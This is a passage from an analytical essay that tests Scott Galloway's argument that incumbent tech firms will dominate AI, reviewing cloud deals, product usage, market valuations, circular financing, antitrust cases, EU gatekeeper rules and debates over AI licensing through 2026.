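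Microsoft and OpenAI have since moved further apart. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025 and its right to match other providers' offers that October. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* shows that its investments in OpenAI added $207 million to its profit from July to September 2026, after reducing it by $3.1 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to stay largely in charge through a special class of share.

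*AI poses a new antitrust problem*, a Financial Times opinion piece by a former litigator at the US Federal Trade Commission, describes the large cloud companies as taking "controlling stakes" in AI companies so that the industry develops in a way that suits their infrastructure. The claim about infrastructure is easier to defend than the claim about control, because a company that owes three cloud providers $269 billion has to plan around their servers regardless of who holds its voting shares.

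### Consumer products

Microsoft can put Copilot into Windows and Office, but that distribution did not make it one of the most used AI products in 2025. By the companies' own figures from that year, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October. Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, Meta AI had more than a billion, and all of Microsoft's Copilots together had about 150 million. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, so ChatGPT's lead over Gemini was larger than it looks. Meta's total includes people who tried the assistant inside WhatsApp or Instagram, where they see it without looking for it.

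Google has gained ground since. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had reached a billion users. Google can promote Gemini on Android phones, but its models also improved over that year, so it is unclear from the total how much each contributed. Chatbots have not damaged Google's main business so far, as revenue from search and related services rose 12% to $63.4 billion. Distribution evidently gets a product in front of people, but Copilot suggests that this achieves little if they prefer another one.

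Personal agents may be different. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) sets out the argument of *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*, a 2026 report on these agents by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released agents that can shop, book travel or deal with government services for a user. Each company wants its agent to replace dozens of apps and websites. A company that succeeded could charge merchants high commissions, favour whoever paid it, and use what it knew about people to set the highest price each would accept.

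Colville expects incumbents to have the advantage because they can promote an agent through products they already own and give it access to data that rivals cannot reach. He lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that promote the companies' assistants, supply them with data, or both. Access to data could matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, since ChatGPT can answer a question about Portugal without seeing anyone's inbox, but an agent that rebooks a cancelled flight needs the ticket, the calendar and a means of payment.

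The argument is still a forecast. Counting Google's products measures its opportunity rather than how many people use its agent. Microsoft had the same kind of opportunity with Copilot. Colville himself thinks the dangers are smaller where users can easily change agents. Apple controls the iPhone but is still struggling to make Siri work well.

### Why market value misleads

Much of Galloway's evidence that the incumbents have gained is rising share prices, including the $8.2 trillion he counted in January 2025. Those prices move when investors change their minds about profits years away, interest rates or a company's managers, even if customers spend the same amount.

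Nvidia lost about $800 billion of market value in the week in November 2026 when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026). Five days after the resignation, it reported that its revenue had doubled in a year. Tangermann (2026), in *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia*, noted that the shares were back at their early July 2025 price, so Nvidia had gained no market value in sixteen months. At that price, about $160, the shares cost some 15 times annual profit at the latest quarterly rate. That is low for a company growing so fast and suggests that investors doubt the profits will last.

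Galloway knew that share prices could rise faster than earnings. In *Bubble.ai*, Galloway (2024) updated a calculation from The Economist. The combined market value of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had risen by $3 trillion during the AI boom, while forecasters expected generative AI to add $20 billion to their cloud sales in 2024. Investors were therefore paying $150 for each dollar of expected AI revenue. Before the boom they had paid about $10 for each dollar of Microsoft's revenue, $5 for Alphabet's and $4 for Amazon's. Galloway estimated that the three companies would need another $500 billion of annual revenue to return to those levels, on top of continued growth in their other businesses. Dividing $3 trillion by $500 billion gives six, which is close to the average of the three earlier ratios.

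The calculation attributes the entire rise in the value of three very large companies to AI. It also compares a price that reflects expected earnings in all future years with a new product's revenue in its second year, which would make almost any young business look absurdly overvalued.

Later results make the $500 billion look more attainable. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the three cloud businesses added about $39 billion of quarterly revenue, or $157 billion a year. That is nearly eight times the $20 billion in Galloway's calculation and almost a third of the $500 billion, although some of it would have come without AI. But the older ratios came from companies that spent far less on data centres. Shareholders value a dollar of revenue that needs so much equipment less than a dollar from search advertising, so $500 billion may no longer be enough.

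### Circular financing

By the following autumn, Galloway worried more about where the revenue came from. *How Does the End Begin?* (Galloway, 2025) describes "circular financing", in which money passes between companies in a way that hides the true level of customer demand. His main example was Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend the money on Nvidia's chips. Another was OpenAI's promise to pay Oracle $300 billion, which it didn't have, for data centres Oracle hadn't built. Similar deals were common before the dot-com crash, in which the Nasdaq stock market lost 77% of its value.

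Suppose Nvidia buys $100 of new OpenAI shares and OpenAI spends the $100 on Nvidia's chips, which cost about $25 to make at Nvidia's margin. Nvidia reports $100 of sales and $75 of gross profit, but it has $25 less cash than before. It has swapped chips that cost $25 to make for shares priced at $100. The shares keep their value, and the profit is real, if people later pay OpenAI enough for what the chips produce; otherwise Nvidia never receives the reported profit in cash.

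Deals of this kind cannot explain most of Nvidia's sales. The $100 billion was set out in a letter of intent, to be fulfilled in stages as OpenAI built data centres, and the $30 billion pledged in February 2026 was much smaller. Even $100 billion spent in one year would be less than a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its current rate. A more worrying loop is the wider one, in which cloud providers buy chips partly to serve OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay them partly with money from investors, including the cloud providers themselves. Anthropic now has positive cash flow, so its customers cover a good part of what it pays, while OpenAI is still making losses and needs new investors to keep paying.

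OpenAI's value rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $1.25 trillion, and by early November 2026 it had reportedly raised $11 billion at the higher valuation, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Landymore reports that OpenAI was then struggling to complete a $20 billion round. Anthropic listed at slightly less than expected. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's shares dropped 7% after its October results because investors were worried about how much cash it was using. These are signs of doubt, but they fall well short of the crash Galloway feared.

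### What a crash would do

A crash could even strengthen the largest companies. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals after a bust like those of the American railways, unless regulators act first. Fortune (2026) counts three railway booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, with spending peaking at nearly 5% of GDP in the early 1870s. The tracks survived under new owners. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the mileage, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

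Incumbents are better placed to survive than many railway companies were. Galloway's 2025 essay cites a rule of thumb from the analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren, who would worry if companies' own cash covered less than a quarter of their capital spending. Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion in cash over the twelve months to September 2026, about 80% of its capital spending. OpenAI has no older business to help fund its spending, and it might have to sell itself or its data centres cheaply if investors lost confidence.

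The dot-com crash is a counterexample, and Galloway himself supplies the facts. When the market peaked in 2000, Google was young and only second in search, and Facebook did not exist. The "safe" investment was Cisco, which sold the equipment that the internet ran on. Its shares had risen forty-fold in five years, then fell with the rest of the market. A crash might therefore hurt Nvidia badly and leave cheap data centres for companies not yet founded. Open-weight models would also survive the failure of their makers, as Princeton CITP points out, whereas a failed railway company lost its management and credit. Anthropic, which had $131 billion in hand before its listing raised more, could be among the buyers. Wheeler's outcome is more likely for OpenAI than for challengers in general.

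### The verdict for each layer

Galloway was right about chips. Nvidia has made enormous cash profits as well as gaining market value, and the companies best able to compete with it include other incumbents, such as Amazon.

The incumbents are winning the revenue in cloud services but have not yet earned back what they have spent. Their gain depends on whether customers, above all OpenAI, can honour contracts worth many times those customers' current income.

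Galloway's argument was wrong about the companies that build AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, both small in 2022, share the technical lead with Google and have built businesses with tens of billions of dollars in sales. Incumbents receive a large share of the proceeds through minority stakes and compute contracts, but Anthropic remains a separate company from Amazon, and OpenAI from Microsoft.

No single company has won in consumer products. OpenAI built one of the most widely used chatbots without the advantage of being a default option, Google has nearly caught up with it or passed it, and Microsoft's bundling has achieved little with consumers. Company accounts are less useful in this layer than in any other for assessing Galloway's claim that users gain most, because a person who gets a useful answer from a free chatbot adds nothing to any company's revenue.

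## Antitrust action and Galloway's other remedies

Galloway wants governments to act against the largest technology companies, and his main evidence is that earlier lawsuits made room for new companies. *Searching for a Breakup* starts with IBM, which dominated computing when the US government sued it. IBM stopped giving its software away with its machines, so other companies could sell software, and six years later Bill Gates and Paul Allen founded Microsoft. By 1998 Windows had over 90% of the market for PC operating systems, and the Justice Department sued Microsoft for using Windows to push its own browser. Microsoft settled, and computer makers became freer to install rival software.

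Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in the year of the antitrust lawsuit against Microsoft. When Microsoft later tried to compete with Google in search and on phones, it could no longer rely on bundling and exclusive deals, and Galloway thinks its products were worse. He thinks Google probably wouldn't exist today without the case. In his view, the cycle takes about 25 years, so action against Google in 2023 could do for AI companies what the Microsoft case did for Google.

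Galloway did not expect the trial to break up Alphabet, but he wanted to separate YouTube from Google. He expected that Alphabet's board would then demand a new video service, YouTube's board would ask how to compete in text search, and advertisers would pay less. The prediction about search is optimistic, since Microsoft has spent many years and a great deal of money on Bing without getting close to Google. For AI, the more important effect might be on training data, because an independent YouTube would have less reason than Google to refuse to sell its videos to Google's challengers.

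### Did the lawsuits make room?

The IBM lawsuit is only loosely connected to Microsoft's rise. IBM announced in June 1969 that it would sell software separately, five months after the government sued, but no court ruled against it and the government dropped the case in 1982. The change also concerned mainframe software, while Microsoft made its fortune on personal computers. *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) describes a different opening for Microsoft, which came when IBM built its PC from other companies' components, with Microsoft's operating system and Intel's processor. The legal scholar Tim Wu has argued that the pending lawsuit made IBM more cautious about controlling the whole machine. IBM was also in a hurry, and buying parts was quicker than designing them.

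The link from Microsoft to Google is better supported. Gates said in 2019 that the lawsuit had distracted Microsoft, and that people would otherwise be using Windows phones instead of Android. He has an obvious interest in blaming the government for a market he lost, but Microsoft did change its conduct. In 2007 Google complained that Windows Vista favoured Microsoft's desktop search tool, and Microsoft agreed to let users choose another.

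However, Google was already winning before the settlement. In 2000, Yahoo chose Google to answer its users' searches. Microsoft's browser sent searches typed into the address bar to Microsoft's own search service, but people went to Google anyway. The case probably made it harder for Microsoft to obstruct Google, which is a weaker claim than Galloway's. The case came too late to help Netscape, whose treatment by Microsoft had prompted it.

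In his May 2024 interview with Tech.eu, Galloway said that much of the value of antitrust action comes from scrutiny rather than actual breakups. This fits his historical examples, IBM and Microsoft, because the government broke up neither company (in 2001 an appeals court overturned an order to split Microsoft). It fits less well with his demand, in the same interview, that the largest technology companies "need to be broken up".

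Galloway bases his case for breakups on Standard Oil, which the government split in 1911, and AT&T, which it split in 1984. John D. Rockefeller became the world's richest man because the parts of Standard Oil were worth far more than the whole. Galloway also told Tech.eu that all seven companies carved out of AT&T were worth more than the original within about eleven years. But US share prices overall nearly tripled over the same period, and after 1911 the spread of the car raised demand for petrol. Higher share prices also don't show that customers gained. If the complaint is that shareholders in a few companies take too much, making them richer is an odd remedy. Galloway openly says that he owns Amazon shares and hopes for a breakup because he expects to profit.

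Patents are better evidence. The economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that US inventors' telecommunications patents rose by 19% after the AT&T breakup, and that companies outside the old Bell System accounted for the increase. The main loss was at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, whose scientists had invented the transistor and the Unix operating system. Profits from the telephone monopoly had paid for research with no immediate use. Equipment makers with less money later took over the laboratory, and in 2008 its owner gave up basic research in physics. Alphabet now pays for similar research, including the work that produced the transformer, and Galloway does not discuss in his essay what would happen to that research after a breakup.

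### Rules in advance or evidence first

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman agree with Galloway about concentration but think lawsuits are too slow to fix it. A case begins after the harm, deals with one company at a time and can last for years. American courts have also made such cases harder to win. A company that accuses a rival of selling below cost must show that the rival could later recover its losses. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that AT&T charged competing internet providers high wholesale prices while selling its own service cheaply. A cloud provider could use the same pricing against an independent model maker.

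They want rules that apply before anyone has proved harm:

- Separation: a company that rents out cloud computing could not also sell models or applications. A law of 1906 similarly stopped American railways from carrying goods for companies in which they had a stake.
- Equal access: a cloud provider could sell models, but would have to offer everyone the same published prices.
- Interoperability: customers could move between cloud providers more easily, much as phone users can keep their number when they change network.
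- A public option: the government would run its own cloud service in competition with private ones.

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation to equal access because separation is easier to enforce. A regulator only has to see which businesses a company is in. To enforce equal access, it has to check the company's prices and how it treats its customers, and the customers who could report violations may be afraid to upset a supplier they depend on.

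Separation today would force Google to choose between its cloud business and Gemini. If it followed the railway law closely, Amazon and Microsoft would also have to sell their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI or stop serving them. Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, counters that if regulators had obstructed such deals, only the incumbents could have afforded to build large models. OpenAI was losing money and needed billions of dollars for compute, which venture capital funds might not have provided. Microsoft supplied the money and machines for OpenAI's research.

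Barnett also doubts that a cloud provider gains much by driving out model makers. Suppose customers will pay $100 for an AI service, and everything except compute costs $60. A cloud provider with no rivals can already charge $40 for the compute, so taking over the service itself would earn it nothing more. He accepts an exception when the independent company could come to threaten the monopoly, as Netscape could have threatened Windows. ChatGPT might be such a threat to Google search. He demands that regulators show harm of this kind before they intervene.

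As evidence that incumbents are diversifying their investments, Barnett reports that thirteen large technology companies invested in 648 AI firms between July 2019 and December 2025. This overstates the number of firms because it adds up each investor's list, counting a start-up such as AI21 once for every large company that backed it. The double counting does not affect his point that most of the investments went to makers of applications and tools rather than large models.

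Narechania and Sitaraman would answer that waiting is also risky, because regulators know too little to act when a technology is new, and by the time they know enough, the companies are powerful enough to stop them. So far the market for models has developed more as Barnett expected, with OpenAI and Anthropic both buying compute from several suppliers. The cloud market looks more like what Narechania and Sitaraman fear, since the same three companies still lead it.

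The US Federal Trade Commission, which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, began studying these partnerships in January 2024. Its staff reported a year later that the partnerships could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud provider and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about a rival. Four days later, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Galloway could credit the scrutiny, but a likelier reason is that OpenAI needed more compute than Microsoft would supply. According to Barnett, the American and European inquiries into such partnerships had either stopped at an early stage or were still open at the end of 2025.

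### American courts

The Justice Department won the case that Galloway wrote about but did not get the remedy it wanted. Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search text advertising. PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy* reports that in September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and instead ordered it to share data and search results with competitors. The order lasts six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

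AI was one reason for Mehta's restraint. According to PPC Land, he thought the technology could still transform search, and he noted that chatbots were already answering questions for tens of millions of users who would once have turned to a search engine. Galloway expected action against Google to make room for AI challengers, whereas Mehta concluded that he could do less because challengers had already arrived. ChatGPT appeared two years after the government sued Google but before the trial began. The usual explanation for Google's slow start with chatbots is that it feared their mistakes would damage its reputation, though the lawsuit may have made it more cautious.

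The order bars Google from making exclusive deals for its Gemini AI app as well as for search, but Google can still pay to be the default. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) calls the limits on Google's contracts modest.

Both sides have appealed. In *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) sets out Google's view that people use its search engine because they want to, and that the court underrated competition from well-funded start-ups. The states that sued alongside the Justice Department want a ban on payments for default positions. They argue in a brief, quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, that without a ban Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". The two sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as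 early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. That date is six years into the case, which supports the complaint that antitrust is slow.

The FTC did worse against Meta. It sued in 2020 to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025, when the judge found that Meta no longer had a monopoly because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC has appealed, and Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce asked the court in August 2026 not to revive the case. Barnett cites surveys in which the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. Instagram's share rose from 52% to 62% in the same surveys, so Meta kept many of those users by owning the service they preferred.

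In September 2026 a court released a ruling that let Google keep its advertising technology business intact. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, the Justice Department and the FTC had then failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

### The European Commission and the cloud

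The European Union has gone further in setting rules in advance. Its Digital Markets Act puts special obligations on "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses rely on to reach customers. In June 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure were gatekeepers, though neither met the law's usual thresholds, as The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported.

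The European Commission's reasoning was close to Galloway's. Its preliminary finding was that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when businesses choose a cloud provider, and that much of the growth in demand for AI stayed with Amazon and Microsoft, according to TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*. The Commission made the finding final in December. Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers* reports that both companies have six months to comply. Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law* explains that the Commission can require gatekeepers to unbundle services and make them work with competitors' products.

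This should help European businesses that want to move their data and software elsewhere. It does less for a challenger that has already promised a cloud provider billions of dollars, and it leaves out Google Cloud, the fastest-growing of the three. The Commission also stopped well short of separating clouds from models. Galloway told Tech.eu that governments find it very hard to break up a company based in another country, and he credited the EU with having the backbone to start regulating at all.

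### Warnings of catastrophe and licences

Some regulation could strengthen the companies it covers. In *Techno-Narcissism*, Galloway criticised Sam Altman, who had told Congress in 2023 that a new federal agency should scrutinise AI models and had offered to help define who should get a licence. Galloway thought this would let OpenAI help decide who could compete with it. He quoted Wu's view that licensing regimes are "the death of competition in most places they operate". Galloway counted OpenAI as an incumbent here, so he was using the word for whichever company was ahead in AI, not for one that had been dominant before ChatGPT.

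Licences favour large companies because much of the cost of complying is the same for companies of any size. If safety tests and lawyers cost $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it on them, while a start-up with $50 million spends 20%. Lawmakers can exempt smaller companies by regulating only the most capable models, but a challenger then has to start paying just as its models begin to catch up.

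The case for licences is that a dangerous model can harm people who never bought it or agreed to the risk. Competition gives each company a reason to cut tests short, and compensation does little if the harm is very large or permanent. Narechania and Sitaraman, who do not favour incumbents, note that governments license pilots and nuclear power plants for safety, and they suggest that some AI models might need licences too. They would also require fair prices and equal access to the cloud, which answers part of Galloway's objection.

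His argument about motives also does not show whether the warnings are true. Altman could gain from a licence and still be right about the danger, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the risks. Galloway himself saw "plausible paths to horrific outcomes" and cited the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as a model of cooperation. That treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while the other signatories agree to go without them, so it restricts entry far more severely than Altman's licences would.

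The argument came up again in November 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require companies building the most advanced models to assess the models' risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

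The charge fits the waiting period less well than other parts of the plan, because the wait would hold back the leading companies most, Anthropic included, and give slower ones time to catch up. The power to block training is closer to what Galloway feared, because officials could use it against a newcomer. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Their support is consistent with Sacks's view that the leaders are protecting their position, but also with all of them being worried by what they had built. Galloway shares Sacks's suspicion but not his conclusion. He told Tech.eu that the technology industry has almost no regulation, and that clear standards help new companies by making the rules easier to understand.

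### The 2026 boycott

In February 2026 Galloway appealed to consumers instead of governments with a campaign called Resist and Unsubscribe, which asked Americans to cancel subscriptions and cut spending for a month. The main targets included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a second group included companies he linked to federal immigration enforcement. He wanted to put pressure on the Trump administration over its immigration raids, and any increase in AI competition would have been a side effect. He believed the president ignored protesters but would listen to markets and technology executives.

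A boycott of this kind can reduce a company's value by more than it reduces its income. By late 2026 investors valued OpenAI at about 25 times its annualised revenue. At that ratio, one person who permanently cancels a $20 monthly subscription reduces OpenAI's annual revenue by $240 and its value on paper by about $6,000. A million people would have to cancel to cut revenue by half a percent, and those who resubscribed in March would have cost the company $20 each.

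The campaign had no clear effect on the companies' later results. Google's search revenue and all three large cloud businesses grew strongly in the third quarter. OpenAI's revenue leveled off in the autumn, but more than six months after the campaign, when the company was also losing business customers to Anthropic. Nvidia and the cloud providers, which have gained most reliably from AI, sell mainly to other companies, so households have few AI subscriptions with them to cancel.
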